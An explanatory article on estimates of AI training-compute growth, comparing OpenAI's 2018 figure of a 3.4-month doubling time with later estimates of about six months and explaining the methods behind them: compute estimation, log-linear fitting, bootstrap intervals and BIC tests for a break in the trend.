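# Revised estimates of how fast AI training compute grows, and the slowdown at the frontier after 2018

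## Training compute, doubling times and the 3.4-month estimate of 2018

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model, the run that produces the version its developer releases. It has grown by a factor of about a billion since 2012. AlexNet, an image classifier from that year, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which had the largest publicly known training run as of July 2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

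Researchers have mostly described the growth of training compute as exponential, but their estimates of its rate differ. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later studies, which covered more models and longer periods, estimated a doubling time of about six months and found signs that growth in the largest runs slowed around 2018. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 200 times as much growth as doubling every six months. Anyone who uses the trend to forecast what developers will be able to train, or what it will cost them, needs to know which estimate applies to which models and years.

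### The units, and why they describe a single run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip completes per second. OpenAI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, as does *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database. Neither organisation gives extra weight to higher-precision operations. OpenAI also tried to count the operations a training run actually performs, which are well below the number the chips could perform at their rated speed.

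OpenAI measured large totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, though OpenAI rounds it to 10²⁰. AlexNet's training compute was between 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, depending on the method of estimation.

Epoch AI calculates a modern model's training compute by adding up the compute used for pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and for the fine-tuning that follows. This total leaves out most of what a developer's computers do. OpenAI chose compute per model over the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest datacenter because it expected this measure to track the power of the best models most closely. In 2018, the compute used in one training run differed from a whole datacenter's capacity partly because only so many chips could work usefully on one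 model at once. A company with ten times the chips could therefore not necessarily train a model with ten times the compute.

Developers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, and their papers often leave those trials out. Partly for this reason, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only the final training run of each system in its dataset.

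The omitted part is large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of operations, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy.

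A company's largest training run and its total computing can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in GPT-4.5's. Yet OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The supply of chips can also grow at a different rate from the largest runs, so none of these rates can be substituted for another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x/year since 2024.

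### Doubling times and annual growth factors

Some researchers report growth as a doubling time in months and others as a factor per year. The conversion is short. If training compute starts at C₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T).

The annual growth factor g is the compute at one date divided by the compute twelve months earlier. The starting value C₀ cancels, which leaves

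g = 2^(12/T), or, solved for the doubling time, T = 12 / log₂(g).

A doubling time of six months means two doublings a year, or growth of 4x/year. Growth of 5x/year means log₂(5) ≈ 2.32 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months. Another common measure in research papers is the slope in orders of magnitude per year, log₁₀(g), where g is the annual growth factor. Growth of 4x/year is a slope of about 0.6.

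| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | about 3,100x |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x | about 1,500x |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 9.9 months | 2.3x | about 67x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | about 6x |

The last row shows a common reading of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

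The doubling time is in the denominator of the exponent, so a one-month change matters most when the doubling time is short. Lengthening it from 3.4 to 4.4 months lowers total growth over five years by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of four for going from five to six months and only about 1.5 for going from 9.9 to 10.9 months.

When growth is this fast, even rounding the doubling time visibly changes forecasts. OpenAI described its trend both as a 3.4-month doubling and as roughly tenfold growth each year. Exactly tenfold growth corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months and yields 100,000x after five years, half of what a 3.4-month doubling gives. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, while the later text of the post gives 3.4. That tenth of a month adds about 40%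 to the five-year total, so forecasts built on the 2018 trend are quite uncertain even without questions about the data.

### What OpenAI found

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems, aiming to be accurate within a factor of two or three. They chose relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to make an estimate. The earliest landmark in the series is AlexNet, from September 2012. Later entries include image classifiers, a speech recogniser, Google's neural translation system and a program that played the video game Dota 2. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, comes near the end. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and the line of best fit through the 15 systems doubles every 3.4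 months.

The 3.4-month doubling time is consistent with the total rise in compute. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is 320,000 or 340,000 times AlexNet's, depending on which of the two AlexNet figures is used. That is a little over 18 doublings, since 18 doublings multiply compute by 262,144. At 3.4 months each, 18 doublings take about 61 months, the time from September 2012 to October 2017.

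The estimate depends little on exact compute counts. If OpenAI overstated AlphaGo Zero's compute by a factor of three, the rise would be 100,000-fold and the doubling time between the two systems about 3.7 months. An understatement by the same factor would make the doubling time about 3.1 months. For it to be six months, AlphaGo Zero would have to have used about 260 times less compute than OpenAI thought. An error of that size is not plausible for a system whose developers published so much about it, so the later revisions of the growth rate must come mainly from differences in which systems researchers include and which years they cover.

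The estimated growth rate depends on which systems are included. OpenAI's appendix lists several important results that needed little compute and that Amodei and Hernandez left out of the trend. One is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, only about 16 times AlexNet's total. A line drawn from AlexNet to the Transformer doubles every 14 months, although it ends just four months before AlphaGo Zero. Leaving out the Transformer was consistent with OpenAI's claim, which concerned only the largest runs. The 3.4-month figure therefore describes a handful of projects that used unusually large amounts of compute, not AI research in general, and with only 15 data points, even the estimate for the largest projects is sensitive to a few of them.

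OpenAI attributed the growth partly to faster and more specialised chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results from 2012 to 2014 needed between one and eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100. Later methods, such as training on much larger batches of examples at a time, could spread the work over many more machines.

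OpenAI calculated that chip progress alone, with a two-year doubling, would have multiplied compute only sevenfold over the period. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network, and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. The older figures are rougher and are meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but errors of that kind are far too small to explain the difference between the two periods. This difference made the growth after 2012 look like a departure from the earlier trend that needed continued effort and money to sustain.

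### Cost as the eventual limit

OpenAI's Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, but they thought both limits were some way off. The largest runs of the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world's hardware budget was about $1 trillion a year. They concluded that the trend in training compute could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

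Two months later Ryan Carey worked out roughly when the money would run out. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of a given amount of computation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, much too slowly to compensate. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Subtracting the two rates exactly gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the dates that follow forward by a few months.)

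Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A technology company that spent $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government project with $200 billion, or 1% of national output, could keep up for five to six. If new chips made computation a further thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey therefore estimated that it would last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years with proven hardware alone.

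Carey's dates are upper bounds because they mark when the trend would become unaffordable. Growth could slow well before then if developers saw too little return on larger runs or could not build the clusters quickly enough.

### The estimates that followed

The 3.4-month trend did not last. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the largest training run would have taken about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 50,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI's post, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. A year later Sevilla and colleagues put the doubling time at about six months for most models since 2010, and at about ten months for a separate group of very large ones. In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarizing growth as 4-5x/year for both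 notable and frontier models, and reported a slowdown at the frontier around 2018. Its more recent estimates are 4.4x/year for training compute since 2010 and 5x/year for the leading language models since 2020.

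## How a growth rate is fitted to a set of training runs

These growth rates all come from much the same procedure. A researcher estimates each model's training compute, chooses which models to include, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Some researchers then test whether a line with a bend or a jump fits better.

### Estimating the compute of one model

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, researchers can often work it out by counting operations. A neural network handles each training example in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network's weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so

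training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × number of epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

OpenAI worked through AlexNet this way. AlexNet's forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, which count as two FLOP each, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs:

3 × (2 × 0.75 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

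That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own total is 0.0054, presumably because it started from less rounded inputs.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. AlexNet's developers reported training for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI took 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, and assumed 33% utilisation:

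2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's two totals differ by only 7%, although the calculations share no inputs.

The two methods do not always agree so closely. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google system that designed other neural networks, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from the hardware. In a comparison in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

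Counting operations is especially simple for language models. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, the formula includes only the parameters active for that token.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually depend on a guess about utilisation. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% utilisation, so a researcher who assumes 40% will usually be off by at most a third. The number format can matter more, because chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. In Epoch AI's table of typical hardware for 2018, the peak speeds for the two formats differ almost twelvefold. If a paper does not name the format, the researcher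 has to infer it from the year and the developer.

A few estimates contain much bigger guesses. The production version of Google's neural translation system, one of the 15 systems in OpenAI's trend, trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in the paper, but for one epoch instead of ten, so it needed 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied its hardware-based estimate for the paper's version by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days.

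Epoch AI grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. It expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value and a "likely" one to be within a factor of ten. A "speculative" estimate can be off by a factor of about 30. Epoch mostly uses this grade for models whose developers disclose very little.

### Choosing which models to include

Sevilla and colleagues included only models that learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. Each model also needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important gain in performance or a notable deployment. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used their judgement to choose models from 2020 onward.

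They also removed models that used very little compute for their time, meaning more than two standard deviations below the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models published within a year and a half of them. This removed five of 123 models, often from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. The researchers first picked out the outliers by eye and then set a cutoff that matched.

The criteria have since changed. Under the June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or comparable historical significance. A model also qualifies if its training cost is above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models at their discretion. In July 2026, Epoch AI's overview of the same database still gave the citation threshold as 1,000.

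The cost rule selects models partly by their training compute, which is the quantity being studied. Almost no models cost $1 million to train before the mid-2010s, so the rule adds expensive models only to the later part of the sample. This probably makes growth look somewhat faster than it would under the 2022 criteria.

A bias distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. Suppose the models in a sample always use ten times the compute of typical AI research. The fitted line is then ten times too high throughout, but its slope is correct. If the excess instead builds up steadily from nothing to tenfold over ten years, it adds 0.1 orders of magnitude a year to the slope, which is enough to make true growth of 4x/year look like 5x/year.

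Most of the biases that Sevilla and colleagues list could change over time in this way. They relied on academic publications, which cover closed commercial systems poorly, so their sample would lose large models if companies became more secretive. They also relied on papers in English, though they thought this mattered little because most research appears in English.

Some papers omit details such as the training time, which can noticeably affect a fitted rate. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into chip speed, number of chips and training time, and fitted a rate to each separately. The three rates multiply to about 3.6x/year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2x/year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since the missing details vary from model to model.

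Old low-budget papers are harder to find, so a wider search would add many small recent models but fewer small old ones, which would lower the later end of the line. Sevilla and colleagues expected this to make the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer. Epoch AI's much larger database still has this imbalance. In June 2026 it held 1,801 language models from 2018 onward, 131 from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

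The effect of preferring notable models is harder to assess, because the preference favours models that are both large and recent. Sevilla and colleagues thought it lengthened their estimated doubling time, since the largest recent models in their data had grown more slowly than the rest. But if large models are overrepresented only in the later years of the sample, they raise the later end of the fitted line and shorten the estimated doubling time. The net effect depends on which of these biases is stronger.

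Estimating growth among only the largest runs requires a narrower sample. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting a line to record-setting models, because a few unusually expensive projects are likely to dominate the fit. One enormous run can also keep every later model out of the sample for years. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by compute at its release, which reduces this problem because an enormous run takes up only one of the ten places.

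### Fitting the line

The researcher now has a release date t, in years, and a training compute C for each model. A log-linear fit is the straight line

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

that comes closest to the data, in the sense that it minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The logarithm makes exponential growth a straight line. It also gives equal weight to equal ratios, so a model at twice the trend counts the same whether the trend stands at 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

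The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so the doubling time is about 3.6/b months. If y is log₁₀(C), and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y over all the models, the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)².

Each model's effect on the slope therefore depends on how far its date is from the average date. A model near either end of the period can tilt the line the most, while one in the middle can raise or lower the whole line but barely tilts it.

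An invented dataset shows how large the effects are. Suppose developers release one model a year from year 0 to year 5, and training compute rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. The six models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.6. A second version continues the same line to year 10, giving eleven models and a final value of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what happens when a researcher overestimates the last model's compute by a factor of two, or adds a model with 100 times the compute that the trend predicts for its year.

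| Change to the data | Six models over five years | Eleven models over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0x/year (6.0 months) | 4.0x/year (6.0 months) |
| Last model overestimated twofold | 4.4x/year (5.6 months) | 4.1x/year (5.9 months) |
| Extra model, 100 times the trend, in the last year | 6.1x/year (4.6 months) | 4.7x/year (5.4 months) |

Compute grows a million-fold in the longer dataset, so a twofold error changes the doubling time by only a few days, even at the very end of the period. The extra model changes the doubling time by more than two weeks in that dataset and by six weeks in the shorter one. Projected five years ahead, the six-model trend gives 1,000-fold growth in compute without the extra model and about 8,700-fold with it. Dropping such a model from a sample has an equal and opposite effect.

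Real models do not lie exactly on a line, so the fitted slope depends on which models are in the sample. Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much the slope could vary. From a sample of n models, a computer draws n at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some models appear several times and others not at all. It then fits a line to the new sample and records the slope. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form the 95% confidence interval.

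In each repetition, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2 to allow for errors. They drew this factor evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely. These errors mostly cancel out, and in the eleven-model dataset they would typically move the estimated growth rate from 4.0x/year to between 3.8x and 4.1x/year.

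Most of the interval's width therefore comes from differences between models, which can be as large as the roughly 20,000-fold gap between the Transformer and AlphaGo Zero.

The bootstrap captures some of the influence of extreme models, because each model is absent from roughly a third of the resamples. It cannot account for models missing from the original sample or for errors that grow over time. For example, if utilisation had risen from 25% to 50% over ten years while researchers assumed a constant 33%, they would estimate growth of 3.7x/year when the true rate was 4.0x/year, and the random factors would not reveal the error.

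Intervals from different studies are also not directly comparable. In 2024, Epoch AI mostly reported 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% intervals from the same data if the slopes follow a bell curve.

### Testing for a change in the growth rate

A single line gives one growth rate for the whole period, even if growth sped up or slowed down along the way. To check for such changes, Epoch AI compared four descriptions of the trend in its 2024 analysis. With y again standing for log₁₀(C) and τ for the break date, they are:

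- A simple exponential, y = a + bt, has one growth rate throughout.
- A kinked exponential, y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ), has slope b before the break and b + c after it. The two parts meet at τ, so compute does not jump.
- A discontinuous fit uses two separate lines, one before τ and one after. Both the level and the growth rate can change.
- A hyperbolic fit has a growth rate that itself keeps rising. In its usual form, y = a − m × log₁₀(T − t) with a positive m, compute heads towards infinity at a finite date T. It can describe an acceleration but not a slowdown.

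A kinked or discontinuous fit can never have larger squared errors than the simple line, because either one can reproduce that line exactly. A better fit is therefore no evidence of a break by itself. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each extra parameter:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where n is the number of models in the sample, k is the number of fitted parameters, and L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted trend assigns to the observed data. Lower scores are better. If the scatter around the trend follows a bell curve, the formula becomes

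BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n) + a constant,

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and the constant is the same for every trend fitted to the same data.

A kinked exponential has two more parameters than a simple one, the change in slope and the break date. With 100 models, these add a penalty of 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2 points, so the kink has to reduce the squared errors by 9% to match the simple exponential's score. Beating that score by 10 points requires a 17% reduction, and beating it by 20 points requires 25%.

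A difference in BIC also translates roughly into odds. If two descriptions seemed equally plausible beforehand, a difference of D points gives odds of about e^(D/2) to 1 in favour of the one with the lower score. Ten points give odds of about 150 to 1, which statisticians commonly treat as very strong evidence, and twenty points give about 22,000 to 1.

Those odds apply only to the two descriptions being compared. If growth slowed gradually over several years, a kinked exponential could score 20 points better than a straight line even though no sudden change occurred. The calculation also treats the AI models as independent, which overstates the evidence when one company releases several similar models.

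Researchers rarely know the break date in advance. Epoch AI tried many dates and kept the one with the lowest BIC, which makes it more likely that random scatter will be mistaken for a break. Suppose growth never changed and a researcher tests for a kink at one fixed date in a sample of 100 models. The fit with a kink will have a lower BIC than the fit without one about 3% of the time. If the researcher tried 20 dates and the tests were independent, this would happen for at least one date nearly half the time. The real figure is lower because neighbouring dates divide the models in almost the same way.

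Counting the break date as a parameter compensates for some of this advantage. But the penalty depends only on the number of models, not on how many dates the researcher tried. BIC also assumes that every parameter affects the fit, but the break date has no effect when there is no break. A lead of two or three points after a search is therefore weak evidence of a break. Chance alone would almost never produce a lead of 20 if the models were independent and their scatter followed a bell curve.

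Epoch AI ruled out break dates that would leave fewer than ten models on either side, which prevents a handful of early or late models from creating a break. It also used cross-validation, fitting the trend to nine-tenths of the models, measuring how well it predicted the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every model had been in the tenth left out.

Epoch AI also repeated its comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples. These tend to favour a break because a resample contains some models more than once, and BIC counts each copy as separate evidence. For notable models as a whole, the simple exponential scored about six BIC points better than the kinked one on the actual data, but the kinked one scored better in 42% of the resamples.

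Leaving models out avoids the problem of copies. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, removed a random 20% of the data points, compared the fits by BIC, and repeated this a few thousand times. The line with a break clearly did better. But any two of these reduced samples share most of their points, so together they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent samples would.

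A single extreme model in the middle of the period can also make growth appear to slow. In the eleven-model dataset, adding a model in year 5 with 100 times the expected compute leaves the slope of the simple line unchanged. But the best kinked exponential then grows 5.5x/year before year 5 and 2.9x/year afterwards, even though nothing slowed down. The simple line still has the better BIC, by 2.4 points. Several such models close together could give the kinked exponential the better BIC, so Epoch AI tested the frontier trend both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

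## The 2022 estimate of about six months

Sevilla and colleagues collected training compute for 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used. A single line fitted to the 98 systems from between 2010 and February 2022 has a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 6.2. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) gives the same result as growth of 4.4x/year, with an interval from 3.8x to 5.3x. The 2018 estimate of 3.4 months, or 11.5x/year, is far outside that interval.

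Release dates account for 70% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The remaining scatter around the trend line has a standard deviation of a little over one order of magnitude, so models commonly used ten times more or less compute than the trend. The line therefore predicts the compute of any one model poorly. The growth rate is better determined because compute along the line rises about 60-million-fold over the period, from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

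In an online summary of the same work, Sevilla and colleagues say that training compute has grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010. That is over 150 times the growth along the fitted line and would imply a doubling time of 4.4 months. The figure probably compares the largest models of 2022 with small ones from 2010.

The paper also gives a range of four to nine months for the years after 2010. This range comes from a row of its summary table labeled "2010 to 2022", but the fitted line in that row rises only from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the row's doubling time of 5.7 months, that rise takes about five and a half years, so the row probably covers only the years up to about 2015. The narrower interval applies to the full twelve years.

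Starting the fit in 2010 rather than 2012 makes little difference. A 2012 start leaves 91 models and gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.9 to 6.7. Many accounts date the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then, some with up to nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet. Leading speech recognition groups also came to favour deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

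The estimated doubling time before 2010 is 21.3 months, with an interval from 16.2 to 31.3 months, based on 19 models going back to 1952. This is consistent with the two years OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. Both studies show a sharp acceleration around the start of the 2010s and differ only in how fast compute grew afterwards.

### Growth in vision, language and games

Different kinds of AI use different network designs, so their compute could grow at different rates. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to each of the larger fields, using models from 2009 to 2022. They put speech, drawing, driving, robotics, recommender systems and other fields with fewer than ten models into one group.

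| Field | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 | 4.0x |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 | 5.7x |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 | 6.3x |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 | 3.4x |

The intervals for vision and language overlap, so the faster growth in language could be due to chance. The difference in the level of compute is clearer, since the trend line for language ends near 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30 times as high as the line for vision.

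The games estimate is too uncertain to use. Its lower limit is negative because some of the lines in the bootstrap slope downward, and a falling trend has a negative doubling time. At the upper limit, compute would take almost three years to double. The sample has only thirteen models, which include huge projects by large companies and much more modest ones. Different games may also need very different amounts of compute, so a line through all of them may not describe any real trend.

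The intervals for the other three groups all exclude 3.4 months, so combining fields with different growth rates cannot explain why the overall estimate is so much slower than OpenAI's.

### Refitting OpenAI's period

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues asked where the difference did come from. They had more models than OpenAI, covered more years, and treated very large models as a separate group. To see how much the number of models mattered, they fitted a line to their own data over OpenAI's period only. It runs from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. (The text of the appendix dates AlphaZero to December 2018, when the journal article appeared. The table of results has December 2017, the month of the preprint, and Epoch AI uses that date too.)

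The 31 models from this period give a doubling time of 3.7 months. This is almost the same as OpenAI's result, although the sample is twice as large and was not limited to models that used a lot of compute. OpenAI's line rises by 1.06 orders of magnitude per year, the line fitted to these 31 models by 0.98, and the line for September 2012 to February 2022 by 0.63. The change of sample therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the two studies. The rest appears only when the fit includes models released after 2017.

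The interval for the 31 models is wide, from 2.8 to 6.2 months. It includes both OpenAI's 3.4 months and the 5.7 months estimated from the longer period, so data up to the end of 2017 could not have ruled out the slower rate.

The two groups' different assumptions about chip speed matter even less. When Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute from a model's hardware, they often assumed that the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, while OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs. In the worst case, 33% was right throughout, and the 10% figure was used for none of the 2010 models, a steadily growing share after that and all of the 2022 models. The true doubling time would then be about 5.3 months instead of 5.6.

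### Why the whole period looks slower than either part

Training compute for the later models, from December 2017 to February 2022, doubled every 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, which is surprising because it is longer than both the 3.7 months for the earlier models and the 4.5 months for the later ones.

| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Fitted line at start | Fitted line at end |
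|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) | 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months (3.3 to 7.1) | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.8) | 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²² FLOP |

Compute grows steeply within each period but drops between them, so a single line through all 93 models rises more slowly than the line for either period. The last two columns show that in December 2017 the line for the early period has reached 10²¹ FLOP, but the line for the later period starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that.

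The size of the effect follows from how least squares works. The slope of a single line fitted to both the early and late groups of models is a weighted average of the slope within each group and the slope of the line joining their centres. The early group's centre is at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in May 2015, and the late group's is at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in January 2020. Between those points compute grows about 700-fold, which is a doubling every 5.9 months, or 0.61 orders of magnitude a year.

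The weights depend on how widely the release dates spread. If developers had released the models at even intervals within each period, the line between the centres would have about three-quarters of the weight, because the centres are almost five years apart. The common slope would then be

0.11 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.61 ≈ 0.68 orders of magnitude a year,

or a doubling every 5.3 months. The actual fit gives 5.7, presumably because the real release dates are uneven and the published endpoints are rounded. Most of the puzzle disappears once the drop is taken into account.

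The early trend line ends so high mainly because of two Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, so the twentyfold drop to the later line in December 2017 does not mean that typical training runs shrank by that much. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, the two programs took more than ten times as much compute as any model before them. They also came near the end of the early period, which gave them a strong effect on the line's slope. If the 31 models were evenly spaced, removing AlphaGo Zero alone would lengthen the doubling time from 3.7 to about 4.1 months. The later sample starts just after both programs, so its line begins at the level of more ordinary models.

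The drop disappears if the data are split at a different date. Sevilla and colleagues also split the models around the start of 2016, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for the 20 earlier models and 6.7 months for the 79 later ones. The earlier line ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the later one starts at 10¹⁹, so the level rises a little at the break. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.6 months, falls between those of the two parts, as one would expect. The very fast growth that OpenAI found depends heavily on its data series ending right after the AlphaGo programs.

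### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues considered two interpretations of these results. In one, a single trend slowed down, with training compute doubling about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. If so, OpenAI's estimate was roughly right for its time, and the 2022 estimate is longer because it covers both the faster and slower years.

On the other interpretation, there were two trends at the same time. A group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo, separated from the rest in late 2015. The paper calls a model large-scale if its training compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time, on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's line was steeper than the trend in ordinary models because it began among ordinary models and ended among large-scale ones. The compute used for ordinary models doubled at about the same rate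 throughout, every 4.5 months before December 2017 and every 4.2 months after it.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends, partly because a single trend fits later growth badly. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021. A single trend that doubled every five months would have produced about seven doublings in the second period. The slower trend that the 2022 paper reports for very large models, which doubled roughly every ten months, would have produced between three and four, which is closer but still too many.

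Their other reason was that they thought companies had begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends suggested. They cited cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures are rough. Carey had put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, less than a third of the estimate they used. The costs show that some budgets were large, but without comparable figures for projects before 2016, they don't show that budgets rose suddenly. Sevilla and his co-authors acknowledged that outsiders could hardly tell whether the projects were a new category or the continuation of a trend.

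Their own fits also support the two-trend interpretation less than they claimed. They wrote that either the longer period or the separation of very large models was enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's estimate. But when they removed the very large models from OpenAI's period, the doubling time rose only from 3.7 to 4.5 months. Adding the later years raised it to 5.7 months without any separation, and removing the very large models produced about half of that reduction in the growth rate.

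The ordinary models show the same puzzle as the full sample. Their doubling time is 4.5 months in the early period and 4.2 in the later one, but 5.7 over both. Separating the very large models reduces the drop in December 2017 from a factor of 20 to a factor of five, so mixing the two groups can explain only part of the drop. The rest may be chance, since the standard error on such a drop is roughly a factor of four for samples of this size and scatter.

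The evidence that growth among notable models followed a single trend that slowed is also weak. The estimated doubling time rose from 3.7 months in the first period to 4.5 months in the second, but the intervals, 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, largely overlap.

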